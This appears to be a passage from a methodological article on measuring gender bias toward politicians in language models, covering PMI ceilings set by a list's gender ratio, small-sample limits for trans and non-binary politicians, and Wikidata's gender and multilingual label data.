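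The choice of list matters most for results that pool men and women. Suppose a model describes 60% of male politicians and 50% of female politicians favourably. The pooled figure is 58.2% on a list with 18% women, 57.3% with 27.5% women, and 55% with equal numbers of men and women. The gap between men and women is ten percentage points on all three lists.

Many bias studies measure the gap between men's and women's scores, and for them the share of women in politics doesn't matter. If scores vary equally within each gender, a list of a given size measures the gap most precisely when it has equal numbers of men and women. With 820 men and 180 women, the margin of error is about 30% larger than with 500 of each.

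Even when a list has equal numbers of men and women, the two groups may come from different periods. In the invented parliament, 53% of the women entered in the last twenty years, but only 21% of the men did. A model that described recent politicians more warmly would therefore describe the women on that list more warmly on average, even if it did not respond to gender. Dropping men at random until the numbers matched would not remove this difference. To measure how a model responds to gender itself, a researcher needs similar numbers of men and women within each country and period.

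## How the ratio of men to women changes word-association scores

Word-association scores measure how strongly a word goes with one gender. Unlike the gap between men's and women's average scores, they depend on the ratio of men to women in a list, because their formula includes each gender's share. The largest study to apply them to politicians is *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models*, by Karolina Stańczak and colleagues (preprint 2021, published 2023). Its English list has about 4.6 men for each woman, which limits how high a score either gender can reach.

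### Filling in a blank beside a name

The researchers tested eleven English models and six multilingual ones, all from the generation of BERT, which Google released in 2018. These models learned by predicting missing words in sentences, so they are suited to filling in blanks. They were small by present standards, with 11 million to 570 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

Each input was only a politician's name and the blank, which came before or after the name depending on the language's word order. The inputs were not full sentences because a sentence's wording can steer the answer. Spanish, for example, has two verbs for "to be", and a template with *estar* would favour adjectives for temporary conditions.

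The researchers kept the words in the model's ranked list that occur as adjectives or verbs in the Universal Dependencies treebanks, which are collections of sentences with grammatical labels. They then reduced each word to its dictionary form, because forms such as the French *beau* and *belle* would otherwise reveal the politician's gender. For each name, they took the 20 most probable adjectives and 20 most probable verbs in English, and 100 adjectives and 20 verbs in the other languages. Every name contributed the same number of words, so women's share of the words matched their share of the names.

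### PMI and its ceiling

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word occurs with one group and how often it occurs overall. For a word w and a gender g,

PMI(w, g) = ln [ p(w | g) / p(w) ]

Here p(w | g) is the word's share of everything the models generated for gender g, p(w) is its share of everything they generated for the whole list, and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of zero means the word is as common for that gender as for the whole list. A positive score means it is more common, and a negative score less common.

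The researchers published the 15 English adjectives with the largest gap between their female and male scores. The table below shows six of them. The last column is calculated from the two rounded scores, so its values are approximate.

| Adjective | PMI with women | PMI with men | How much likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| blonde | 1.7 | −2.2 | about 49 times, for women |
| divorced | 1.5 | −2.4 | about 49 times, for women |
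| pregnant | 1.4 | −2.5 | about 49 times, for women |
| beautiful | 1.5 | −1.4 | about 18 times, for women |
| bolshevik | −3.1 | 0.1 | about 25 times, for men |
| capitalist | −3.4 | 0.2 | about 37 times, for men |

The words most typical of women were often about looks, weakness or marital status, while those most typical of men were often about political beliefs. Similarly, the multilingual models tended to produce "beautiful" and "sweet" for women in English, French and Chinese, and "knowledgeable" and "serious" for men.

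"Blonde" and "capitalist" are almost equally lopsided, yet "blonde" scores 1.7 with women and "capitalist" scores only 0.2 with men. The reason is that p(w), the word's overall frequency, already includes the gender in question. Ignoring the 66 people with another recorded gender,

p(w) = p(women) × p(w | women) + p(men) × p(w | men)

Neither term can be negative, so p(w) is at least p(g) × p(w | g) for each gender. Dividing p(w | g) by p(w) therefore gives at most 1 / p(g), and

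PMI(w, g) ≤ −ln p(g)

A word's association score with a gender is highest when the word occurs only with politicians of that gender. Women make up 17.8% of the English list, so a word can be at most 5.6 times as common among them as on the whole list. Men make up 82.2%, so the limit for them is 1.22 times. The scores are natural logarithms of these ratios, so the maximum is 1.73 for women and 0.20 for men. The highest scores in the published table are 1.7 and 0.2, about as high as the list allows.

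The researchers don't give a base for their logarithms, but their numbers fit natural logarithms. By the equation for p(w), the ratios p(w | g) / p(w) must average 1 when weighted by each gender's share. For "beautiful", 0.178 × e^1.5 + 0.822 × e^−1.4 is 1.00 after rounding. With base-2 logarithms, the sum would be 0.81. A few words fit less well (the sum for "pregnant" is 0.79), perhaps because the researchers averaged the scores of several models.

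Suppose a model generates a word for 0.9% of women and 0.1% of men. On the English list, the word's overall frequency is 0.178 × 0.9% + 0.822 × 0.1%, or 0.242%. The word is therefore 3.71 times as common among women as overall, and its PMI with women is ln 3.71, or 1.31. A word generated for 0.9% of men and 0.1% of women has an overall frequency of 0.758%, because most of the list consists of men. It is only 1.19 times as common among men as overall, so its PMI with men is 0.17. The table repeats the calculation for a list that is 25% women and one that is 50% women.

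| Women's share of the list | Ceiling for women | Ceiling for men | Word nine times likelier for women: PMI with women | Word nine times likelier for men: PMI with men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.8% | 1.73 | 0.20 | 1.31 | 0.17 |
| 25% | 1.39 | 0.29 | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The model treats men and women symmetrically in every row, but someone who saw only the first row might conclude that its stereotypes about women were nearly eight times as strong as those about men.

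### Differences and rankings

Subtracting one gender's PMI from the other's removes the problem:

PMI(w, women) − PMI(w, men) = ln [ p(w | women) / p(w | men) ]

The ratio of men to women affects the formula only through the overall frequency p(w), which cancels. For the word that is nine times as likely for women as for men, the difference is therefore ln 9, or 2.20, on all three lists in the table.

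Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) recommended this difference as a bias measurement in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, partly because it is easy to interpret. In English Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.32, meaning it was 3.7 times as likely to occur near female words such as "she" and "daughter" as near male ones. Scores for a set of American occupations had a correlation of 0.69 with the real share of women in those occupations, close to the 0.71 of two more complicated methods.

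The order of the words within one gender also survives. If r is the number of times likelier a word is for women than for men, then

PMI(w, women) = −ln [ p(women) + p(men) / r ]

A larger r always gives a higher score, so the words most typical of women, or of men, rank in the same order at any ratio of men to women. The ratio does change the gaps between scores. On the English list, words three, nine and a hundred times likelier for men score 0.13, 0.17 and 0.19 with men. Rounded to one decimal place, as in the published table, these become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so a reader can hardly tell a mild association from an extreme one. Words three, nine and a hundred times likelier for women score 0.79, 1.31 and 1.68 with women.

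Normalised PMI does not solve this. It divides the PMI score by −ln p(w, g), where p(w, g) is the probability of the word and the group occurring together. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021) found it particularly useful for image classifiers that choose among a very large number of labels. In the mirrored example above, the difference between the two normalised scores is 0.33 for the word that leans towards women and 0.27 for the one that leans towards men. On a list with equal numbers of men and women, both differences are 0.32. Normalising therefore makes the difference depend on the ratio of men to women, which the plain difference does not.

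### Words too rare to score

The plain difference is unaffected by the ratio of men to women only when the probabilities are known exactly, but researchers have to estimate them from counts. Valentini and colleagues approximate the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, as √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of times the word occurs with each group. The smaller count contributes more to this error, and on a mostly male list it is often the count for women.

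On the English list, a word that a model generates for 100 women and 50 men is about nine times more likely for women, and one that it generates for 462 men and 11 women is about nine times more likely for men. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6.6 to 13 times for the first word and from 5 to 16.5 times for the second, so the second estimate is much less certain.

Rarer words may get no score. If a model never generates a word for a woman, the difference is infinite, and researchers usually either drop the word or replace the zero with a small number. A word that occurs with exactly one woman has to occur with about 139 men to be thirty times more likely for men, while a word that occurs with exactly one man has to occur with only six or seven women to be thirty times more likely for women.

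This may partly explain why 13 of the 15 adjectives in the published table are associated more with women. The study's 2021 preprint lists how many distinct adjectives each multilingual model generated for each gender. One version of multilingual BERT produced 801 in English for men and 615 for women, so at least 186 adjectives never occurred with a woman. If words like these were dropped from the comparison, the table would be missing some of the words most strongly associated with men. But the models may actually have had fewer strong associations with men, and the published table does not include the counts needed to check.

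### Comments about politicians on Reddit

Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2022), in *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, faced the same limit with text written by people. They took 316,743 politicians from Wikidata, of whom 18% were women, and searched for them in comments from 24 Reddit communities. The final dataset had about 10 million comments from July 2018 to December 2019 and mentioned 16,135 men and 3,742 women. Nearly nine in ten comments referred to politicians born in the United States.

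A few famous people skewed the ordinary PMI scores. "Somalian" and "Cherokee" were among the ten words most typical of women. "Somalian" referred mostly to Representative Ilhan Omar, who was born in Somalia, and "Cherokee" to Senator Elizabeth Warren, whose claims of Cherokee ancestry had drawn criticism. The researchers therefore counted each politician once per word, however many comments used it. They also dropped any word that occurred with fewer than three politicians of either gender.

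With this method, the highest score for women was 1.42 ("chairwoman") and the highest for men was 0.17 ("bloke"). The researchers noted that the male scores were close to zero and suggested that the larger number of men might be responsible. The highest possible scores support this explanation. Women were 18.8% of the politicians mentioned, so the maximum was 1.67 for women and 0.21 for men, and "bloke" scored about four fifths of the maximum for men.

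The scores can also be used to work out the likely number of women and men each word described. A score of 1.313 for "facelift" means that 70% of the politicians it described were women, and the smallest counts that fit are seven women and three men. The table shows the same calculation for other words.

| Word | Published PMI | Women | Men | How much likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chairwoman | 1.42 (with women) | 39 | 11 | 15 times, for women |
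| pantsuit | 1.41 (with women) | 10 | 3 | 14 times, for women |
| facelift | 1.31 (with women) | 7 | 3 | 10 times, for women |
| bloke | 0.17 (with men) | 3 | 79 | 6 times, for men |
| prince | 0.16 (with men) | 4 | 82 | 5 times, for men |

"Chairwoman" has eight times the score of "bloke", but it is only two and a half times as lopsided. Even this smaller gap may be partly due to the three-politician minimum. "Bloke" already had the minimum of three women, so it would have needed about 194 men to match "chairwoman". "Pantsuit" was almost as lopsided as "chairwoman" with ten women. The counts are also small enough for chance to matter a good deal. With seven women and three men, the 95% interval for "facelift" runs from about 3 to 39 times.

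Marjanovic and colleagues had two volunteers sort the 100 words most typical of each gender into categories. Words about the body made up 19% of the women's list and 3% of the men's, while words about professions or political beliefs made up 7% of the women's list and 20% of the men's. No words about clothing or family were on the men's list. These percentages depend on how words rank within each gender, so the ceiling does not affect them. But the hundredth word on the men's list scored only a little over 0.10, which makes it about twice as likely for men as for women, so the associations at the bottom of that list are fairly weak.

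Several other results in the study don't involve PMI. Commenters mentioned 6.2% of the men and 6.5% of the women on the Wikidata list, which the researchers took as a sign of equal interest. That comparison relies on Wikidata being equally complete for both genders. Commenters used only a surname in 70% of mentions of men and 22% of mentions of women, and only a first name in 2% and 25%, respectively. These name percentages don't depend on the number of men, but they do depend on who the men are. Donald Trump appeared in 3.2 million comments, about a quarter of all mentions of men, so the figures for men partly reflect how people refer to him.

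The analysis of which politicians appear together did account for the ratio. In the raw figures, a comment about any politician was far more likely to also mention a man than a woman. Generating 100,000 random versions of the data showed what the number of men alone would produce. Compared with these versions, women appeared alongside other politicians more often than chance would predict. Without this comparison, the raw figures would have suggested that commenters treated women as outsiders.

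In a hand-checked sample, the software that matched names to politicians found the right woman only half the time, and the researchers estimate that the dataset captures about 31% of the conversation about women. The missing comments reduce the women's counts, which directly affects the ratio and makes the women's scores less certain.

### Deviation scores and sentiment

Besides PMI, the Copenhagen-led team used a model that Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, had built to study 3.5 million digitised books. It resembles PMI but also takes sentiment into account. For a word w, a gender g and a sentiment s (positive, negative or neutral),

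p(w | s, g) ∝ exp [ m(w) + η(w, s, g) ]

The baseline m(w) reflects how common the word is in general. The deviation η(w, s, g) reflects how much more common it is for that gender and sentiment, and the sign ∝ means the values still need rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The sentiment of each generated word is not labelled, so the model infers it as a latent (hidden) variable, and a penalty applies when the inferred sentiments stray from a sentiment dictionary. A second penalty, L1 regularisation, grows with the size of every deviation and pushes weak ones to zero. The results are averages over 40 settings of the two penalties.

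The words with the largest deviations resembled those with the highest PMI. They included "beautiful", "lovely" and "divorced" for women, and "bold" and "independent" for men. The preprint swaps the headings of the positive and neutral columns, so it lists "beautiful" as neutral. The published version corrects this.

For each gender, the team then counted the positive and negative words among the 100 adjectives with the largest deviations. In the baseline English model, about 39% of the adjectives most typical of men were negative, against 28% for women. The multilingual models were also biased in favour of women in English, but in favour of men in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. In Russian, the words for women were both more positive and more negative, and in Chinese there was no clear pattern. Larger models were not consistently more biased, although the largest version of ALBERT, an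 English model, produced noticeably more negative words for men.

The results for each language depend on the quality of its dictionary. When the team used the dictionaries to classify whole texts, the Arabic one scored 83 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy and the Spanish one 55. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound, since judging single words is easier. Still, a weak dictionary could hide a real difference or create a false one. The ratio of men to women should matter much less here, because each set of 100 adjectives comes from a ranking within one gender.

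The ratio matters more for another of the team's conclusions, that the words typical of men are also common for women, whereas some words are almost exclusive to women. The team based this on the lower deviation scores of men's words, which average 1.3 in the English lists of top words, compared with 3.0 for women's. The ceiling on PMI scores could also explain the gap, because on a list with 4.6 men per woman, even perfectly mirrored associations would give men much lower scores.

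Deviations differ from PMI, but Hoyle and colleagues proved that the two rank words identically if the model leaves out sentiment and both penalties. A deviation then equals the PMI plus a constant, which can differ between the genders. The published deviations reach 3.4 for women and 1.5 for men, above the PMI ceilings of 1.73 and 0.20, so those ceilings don't apply directly to deviations.

A rough test is whether the gap between the genders' scores shrinks when the ratio is less extreme. In theory, the two PMI ceilings differ by the logarithm of the number of men per woman. That difference is 1.53 for the English list of politicians, where the top words' scores differ by 1.7 on average, and 1.49 for the Spanish list, where they differ by 1.0. In the books that Hoyle and colleagues studied, male nouns such as "man" and "king" were about twice as common as female ones, so the ceilings differ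 by only 0.73. The 25 positive adjectives most typical of women in those books average 2.9, against 2.2 for men, and the negative ones average 2.2 for women and 2.1 for men. The gap is smaller in the books, where the ratio is less extreme. But books differ from the output of language models in many other ways, so this is suggestive at best.

Regularisation makes the test harder to interpret. The penalty is the same for a large deviation in either gender, but women contribute less data, so there is less evidence to offset the penalty on their deviations. That should lower women's scores and narrow the gap, which is the opposite of what the team found. The model also learns the baseline m(w) along with the deviations, and raising the baseline while lowering both genders' deviations by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. The size of a deviation therefore depends partly on the penalty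 and on how the fitting procedure splits the total between baseline and deviations.

A mostly male list would therefore produce roughly these low male scores, though the ratio may not be the whole explanation. Fitting the same model to equal numbers of men and women would show how much of the gap remains. Until then, the PMI differences are better evidence of which words the genders share, and they show that at least a few words are strongly male. "Capitalist", for example, was about 37 times more likely for men.

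### Word vectors and frequency

Many studies of bias compare word embeddings instead of counting words. An embedding represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from text, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. To measure gender bias, researchers typically take a word's average similarity to female words such as "she" and "woman" and subtract its average similarity to male words. This score resembles the PMI difference, but the ratio of men to women does not cancel out of it.

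Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, trained embeddings on the 2021 English Wikipedia, where "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million. Frequent words tended to come out as male in two common kinds of embedding, and in one of them, GloVe, rare words also tended to come out as female. To check whether the frequent words were really more male, the researchers shuffled all the words in the text at random and trained the embeddings again. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but removes any real association between words, yet the frequent words still came out as male, with large effects.

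The PMI difference showed no clear link with frequency in either the original or the shuffled text, but it leaned slightly towards men throughout. This is probably partly because the logarithm of a small, noisy count is slightly too low on average, and female words have the smaller counts. So the ratio of men to women can still affect the estimates slightly, even though it cancels in the formula.

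Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, changed the ratio of "he" to "she" directly. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word occurred about a million, then 100,000, then 10,000 times, while "she" stayed close to its original count of about 3.5 million. They then measured the gender bias of 4,384 words that people had already rated as masculine or feminine. Random deletion left the typical contexts of "he" unchanged, so an ideal measure would have given the same scores each time.

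With the embedding method FastText, every word scored as female once "he" was rare enough. With GloVe, even the ranking of words changed. "War" and "battle" could score as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". Comparisons of "African" with "European" and "rich" with "poor" showed similar distortions.

In the embedding experiments, the ratio is that of men to women in the text the vectors are learned from. In the Copenhagen-led study, the models were trained before the team gave them any names, so the list of names could affect the scores but not the models. Rebalancing the list would remove the ceiling effect from the PMI scores, but it would not change anything the models had learned from text that mentions men more often.

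## Non-binary and transgender politicians

The Copenhagen-led team's list of 250,000 politicians has a third group of 67 people, or 66 in the English data, whose gender in Wikidata has a value other than "male" or "female". They are about one in 3,800 politicians in the English data, so the team could measure very little about them.

### Who the 67 people are

An appendix to the 2021 preprint of *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* gives the number of politicians under each Wikidata gender value.

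| Value in Wikidata | Each of the other six languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| transgender female | 55 | 52 |
| transgender male | 4 | 4 |
| non-binary | 4 | 4 |
| genderfluid | 1 | 1 |
| genderqueer | 1 | 0 |
| third gender | 1 | 1 |
| transfeminine | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 67 | 63 |

The English column adds up to 63, but the team reported 66 in both the preprint and the published paper. The calculations below use 66, and the difference is too small to matter for them.

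The team called the group "other" in the preprint and "non-binary" in the published paper. The second name is misleading because a non-binary person is neither simply a man nor simply a woman, whereas a trans woman is a woman whose birth certificate typically said "male". Of the 67 people, 59 have the value for a trans woman or a trans man, and only seven have one of the values "non-binary", "genderfluid", "genderqueer" or "third gender". The published finding of "no patterns for non-binary politicians" is therefore mostly about trans women.

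People can also find it stigmatising to be put in a category called "Other", according to *Modelling Gender Diversity*, a conference abstract on recording gender in research data.

The appendix also lists politicians of unknown gender, whom the team excluded. There were 2,291 of them in English, about 35 times as many as in the trans and non-binary group. The team thought it plausible that non-binary people were overrepresented among them. If 3% of the 2,291 were trans or non-binary, the group would roughly double. In Chinese, 8,341 politicians, or 3.2% of the list, had unknown gender, slightly above the 3% that the team gave as an upper limit for every language.

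### Why a query for women leaves out trans women

Wikidata has separate values for "female" and "transgender female". A query for politicians whose sex or gender is "female" returns only items with exactly that value, so it omits all 55 trans women on the list, and nothing in the results shows the omission.

A researcher can avoid this by listing every value that should count, or by using Wikidata's class tree, in which editors mark some values as subclasses of others. When Metilli and Paolini examined this tree in December 2021 for *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata*, "transgender female" was a subclass of "female", so a query for "female" and its subclasses would have found trans women. But it would have missed the politician recorded as "transfeminine", a value editors had placed under "transgender person". It would also have returned anyone recorded as "assigned female at birth",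 which can describe a trans man.

The class tree also changes over time. Editors removed "transgender female" from the subclasses of "female" in 2014 and restored it in 2016. During those two years, even a query that included subclasses of "female" returned no trans women. The same query could therefore have returned different lists in 2015 and 2017 because of these edits alone.

Counting the 52 trans women on the English list as women and the four trans men as men lowers the ratio only from 4.62 men per woman to 4.61, but it changes which people a study covers. A researcher comparing men and women has no good reason to leave trans women out, and including them does not make the comparison less precise.

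One advantage of the separate values is that researchers can find trans politicians. If editors recorded every trans woman as "female", nobody could use the gender statement to test whether a model treats trans women differently. *Modelling Gender Diversity* objects that the separate values distinguish trans women from other women, and suggests using qualifiers, which are extra details attached to a value. A politician's gender could then be "female", with a qualifier indicating that she is trans. A simple query for women would find her, and so would a more specific query for trans women.

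### What 66 people can show

The team did calculate PMI scores for the group. These are the highest-scoring adjectives and verbs among the words generated by the eleven English models.

| Word | Type | PMI with the third group | How much more common than on the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| approach | verb | 5.8 | about 330 times |
| smaller | adjective | 5.8 | about 330 times |
| militant | adjective | 5.7 | about 300 times |
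| distinctive | adjective | 5.6 | about 270 times |
| await | verb | 5.3 | about 200 times |
| ambiguous | adjective | 5.2 | about 180 times |
| evident | adjective | 5.2 | about 180 times |

These scores can't be compared directly with the highest score for women, which was 1.7, because a group's maximum PMI rises as its share of the list falls. The maximum is about 8.2 for a group of 66 people in 251,262, compared with 1.73 for women. A score of 5.8 is also easy to reach, since a word would get it if the models generated it 12 times in all and only once for someone in the group.

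This can easily happen by chance. Suppose the models' word choices did not depend on gender and a thousand different words each occurred 12 times. About three of those words would occur with someone in the group, and all three would rank at the top of the table. The published paper describes a related problem, that PMI scores calculated directly from observed frequencies tend to be too high.

The team did not publish the counts behind the scores. "Militant" scored −0.3 with women and 0.0 with men. If the team pooled the words from all eleven models, the word's three scores fit counts as small as three occurrences with non-binary and transgender politicians, five with women and 29 with men, or larger counts in the same proportions. If the counts were this small, one non-binary or transgender politician could account for all three occurrences in that group, because three models could each have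 generated "militant" for the same name.

The team also saw no pattern in the words for this group, which in the multilingual models included "similar" and "common" in French and Russian, and "angry" and "unique" in Chinese. They thought the most likely reason was a lack of data.

Simple percentages are also uncertain in a group this small. If a model describes none of the 66 people as "corrupt", a true rate of up to about 4.5% for such politicians is still compatible with that result. With a true rate of p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^66, which falls to 5% when p reaches about 4.5%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 divided by the number of people.

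If instead a model describes about half of the group favourably, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 66) ≈ 0.12

or 12 percentage points either way. For the 44,703 women on the English list, the margin is about half a point.

| Group | People | Highest true rate compatible with no cases | Margin of error near 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, English list | 44,703 | 0.007% | 0.5 points |
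| Third group, English list | 66 | 4.5% | 12 points |
| Trans women, English list | 52 | 5.8% | 14 points |
| People recorded as "non-binary" | 4 | 53% | too few to calculate this way |

The last row uses the exact formula because the rule of three does not work for a sample of four people. A model could describe half of all non-binary politicians as "corrupt" and still, by chance, not use the word for any of these four.

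Small differences in treatment would also be easy to miss. If a model generates some word for 10% of women, its true rate for the third group would have to be about 22% for a study of 66 people to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Testing more models does not help much, because eleven models produce eleven times as many words but still describe the same 66 people, whose names, countries and careers influence every model's answers.

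### Leaving the group out of the main model

The team left the third group out of its main model, which takes sentiment into account. Including it would have added three deviations for every word in the vocabulary, one for each sentiment. The team would have had to estimate these from 1,320 adjectives per English model (20 for each of 66 names), compared with about 894,000 for women. A ranking of the third group's top 100 adjectives would have been mostly noise, and readers might have taken it as seriously as the rankings for men and women.

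A study of gender bias that excludes non-binary and transgender politicians has nothing to report about the people who may face the most bias. Readers can also mistake "we found no pattern" for "there is no bias", when 66 people are too few to show anything but a very large effect. The team could have kept 59 of the 67 people in the main model, without affecting its results, by counting the 55 trans women as women and the four trans men as men.

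Leaving out the remaining eight was reasonable, because no statistical method can show much about eight people. The PMI table is harder to defend, because it gives scores for the group without the counts, which would show how little data the scores are based on.

The team suggested that later studies could collect more data, since its method works for any named people. Metilli and Paolini counted 585 non-binary people of all occupations in Wikidata in April 2022, which would give a margin of error of about four points near 50%. But 98 of them were actors, 90 were writers and 58 were singers, so a fair comparison would be with other people in those occupations and would show little about politicians.

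### How many trans and non-binary people Wikidata records

In Kronk's August 2026 audit, roughly 1,000 of the 5.2 million people with a gender statement (0.02%) were recorded as trans or non-binary. Kronk reports a disparity ratio of 0.02 for this group, compared with 0.57 for women.

The true number is probably higher than Kronk's audit found. Metilli and Paolini had already counted 1,089 trans women, 282 trans men and 585 non-binary people in April 2022, and editors are unlikely to have removed half of them since. More likely, Kronk's audit missed many people, because Metilli and Paolini had already counted about 7.5 million men and women.

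The table compares politicians with everyone else in the 2022 counts, in rates per 100,000 people. "Genderfluid" and "genderqueer" politicians are counted as non-binary, as Metilli and Paolini did.

| Recorded gender | Politicians (2021 preprint) | Everyone in Wikidata (April 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Trans women | 22 | 15 |
| Trans men | 2 | 4 |
| Non-binary people | 2 | 8 |

Non-binary people are about a third as common among politicians as in Wikidata as a whole, though the rate for politicians is based on six people. Metilli and Paolini suggest that barriers may keep non-binary people out of politics, that non-binary politicians may be less open about their gender, and that editors may record it less often for some occupations.

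The team required a birth date before 2001, which may also have removed some non-binary people. About 13% of the non-binary people in Wikidata had no recorded date of birth or death, and nearly 4% were born this century.

All of these rates are far below the general-population estimates that Metilli and Paolini cite, which are about 360 non-binary people and at least 355 trans people per 100,000. Part of the gap exists because editors can rarely establish that someone who died long ago was non-binary. Geography also contributes, with 156 of the 585 non-binary people born in the United States and only 56 in the whole European Union. A comparison between non-binary people and everyone else is therefore partly a comparison between Americans and people from other countries.

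Errors explain some of the gap. In Wikidata's first two years, at least seven bots added gender statements in bulk. Most of these statements came from Wikipedia categories and library databases, but some bots guessed from first names or from the pronouns in an article. These guesses were nearly always "male" or "female", so a non-binary politician would get the wrong value and keep it until somebody noticed. By June 2015, 93.8% of people in Wikidata had a gender statement. Editors also recorded some trans people only as "male" or "female", particularly before August 2013, when Chelsea Manning's announcement that she was a trans woman set off a dispute over her item. The count of 55 trans women on the politician list is therefore a minimum.

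### One property for sex and gender

Many of these problems go back to the property itself. An editor proposed it on 2 February 2013, and it was created two days later. It was named "gender" and allowed the values "male", "female", "intersex" and "unknown", but its Italian, Portuguese and Czech labels referred to sex. In December 2013, after a long discussion, editors renamed the property "sex or gender" in every language.

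The property therefore does not show whether a value describes the sex on someone's birth certificate or the gender they live as. The two match for most politicians, but when a trans politician is listed as "male", a researcher cannot tell which one the editor meant.

Editors have argued about splitting the property ever since. A 2023 study by Weathington and Brubaker, cited in *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata*, traced this debate to 2013. *Assessing knowledge organization systems from a gender perspective* describes calls for separate properties for sex, gender and possibly gender identity, on the grounds that Wikidata already has them for height and weight.

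The practical objection is that editors would have to decide which of the new properties each old value belonged to, for millions of people and usually without a source to base the decision on. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Improve understanding and description of Wikidata gender labels*, a participant in a project that measures gaps in Wikimedia's content concluded that the existing property was the best option available, despite its faults. A better one would need a large effort by the whole community.

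The split had not happened by August 2026. Kronk's audit still used a single property called "sex or gender", and trans men and trans women still had values separate from "male" and "female". Editors may have made smaller changes in 2025 or 2026, such as to the list of permitted values, but a researcher who downloads a list of politicians today faces the same choices as the Copenhagen-led team did.

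### Fuller data and the privacy of living people

More complete records would enlarge the third group and improve the measurements, but they would also put sensitive information about living people into a database that anyone can copy. *Ethical Considerations of Including Gender Information in Open Knowledge Platforms* explains that such data can make diversity visible but can also enable surveillance and targeting.

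Wikidata editors may add a person's sexual orientation only if the person has stated it unambiguously or, after the person's death, if historians widely agree on it, but there is no comparable rule for gender. Beyond Notability notes that the gender property carries no caveats about living or historical people, whereas the ethnic group property does. In *The P21 Problem*, a student project at the University of Washington, Rodriguez argued that the way Wikidata records gender may violate living people's consent and privacy, and proposed guidelines for recording it.

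Applying the stricter sexual orientation rule to gender would protect people but make the data much less useful for counting. Kronk found that only 0.23% of people had a recorded sexual orientation, and 75.5% of those were not heterosexual. Heterosexual people rarely announce their orientation, so few of them have one recorded. If gender followed the same rule, most men and women would probably lose their gender statements, and the data would no longer show the ratio of men to women among politicians.

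The stricter rule also misses many people it is meant to describe accurately. *Queer Religious Representation on Wikidata* looked up everyone profiled by the online LGBTQ Religious Archives Network. About two thirds had no Wikidata item. Excluding people profiled as allies, only 18.4% of those with an item had a recorded orientation other than heterosexual or a gender other than male or female. Many of the people profiled were probably gay men and lesbians whose gender statements were correct, so the figure doesn't measure how often Wikidata gets a trans person's gender wrong.

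A compromise would be to keep the present rule for "male" and "female" and to require a public statement by the person for any other value. This would suit politicians, since many who are openly trans or non-binary have said so in interviews or campaigns. Politicians who have not come out may still be recorded with the wrong value, but the rule would not reveal their gender identity.

Groups this small create a privacy problem for researchers. The politician list has one person recorded as genderfluid and one as third gender, and anyone can look them up in Wikidata. Publishing an average score for either category would mean publishing the score of one identifiable person.

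## Politicians' names across languages

Comparing how a model treats politicians in English and Hindi requires each politician's name in both languages, but Wikidata has no Hindi name for most people. Kronk's August 2026 audit gives, for several languages, the share of people who have a label (a name) and a description (a short phrase such as "Indian politician").

| Language | People with a label | People with a description |
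|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 88.1% |
| German | 68.2% | 44.5% |
| French | 62.5% | 39.2% |
| Spanish | 54.1% | not reported |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 19.8% |
| Hindi | 18.2% | 8.4% |
| Swahili | 5.1% | 1.8% |

The English figure probably results from how Kronk selected people, which would make the other figures shares of people with an English name. The number of speakers doesn't explain the order of the languages, since Hindi has several times as many native speakers as French. Kaffee (2017), in *A Glimpse into Babel*, compared Wikidata's labels with the world's native speakers and found the labels unevenly spread across languages.

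Labels also concentrate on well-known items. A speaker in WikidataCon's *Wikidata and languages* (2019) showed that items most often had labels in two languages, and next most often in one, but Alan Turing's item has his name in more than a hundred (Sälevä and Lignos, *ParaNames 1.0*, 2024). The 2024 version of ParaNames, a collection of Wikidata names for use in translation and name-recognition software, has 140 million names for 16.8 million people, places and organisations, an average of about eight each. A politician with a Hindi label in Wikidata is therefore likely to be more famous than one without.

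### Who adds the labels

In *When Humans and Machines Collaborate*, Kaffee, Endris and Simperl (2019) counted 64.8 million edits to labels, including corrections, in Wikidata's editing history up to March 2019. Bots made 52.8% of them, registered editors 46.5%, and anonymous editors 0.7%. Only 187 bots edited labels, and the busiest made 14.2 million edits, more than a fifth of the total.

The median bot and the median human editor each worked in a single language. Bots tended to edit many items in one language before switching to another, which suits importing a list of names but not adding one person's name in ten languages. Kaffee and colleagues think bots mostly can't translate, but can add names in languages that use the Latin alphabet or transliterate names, respelling them by sound in another script.

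The name "Angela Merkel" has the same spelling in English, French and Spanish, so Wikidata contributors can copy it from one language to another. In a mailing-list message on The Mail Archive, one contributor counted six additions of the same name to one person's item, in French, Dutch, Slovenian, Catalan, Asturian and Albanian. Adding a label in Hindi, Arabic, Chinese or Russian takes more work because somebody has to decide how to respell the name. This probably explains part of the gap between Spanish and Hindi.

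Even so, Kaffee (2021), in *Multilinguality in Knowledge Graphs*, found that Wikidata's labels are better distributed across languages than those on the web of data, the wider collection of linked databases online. Kaffee attributed this to Wikidata's multilingual editors.

### Fallback labels and the default label

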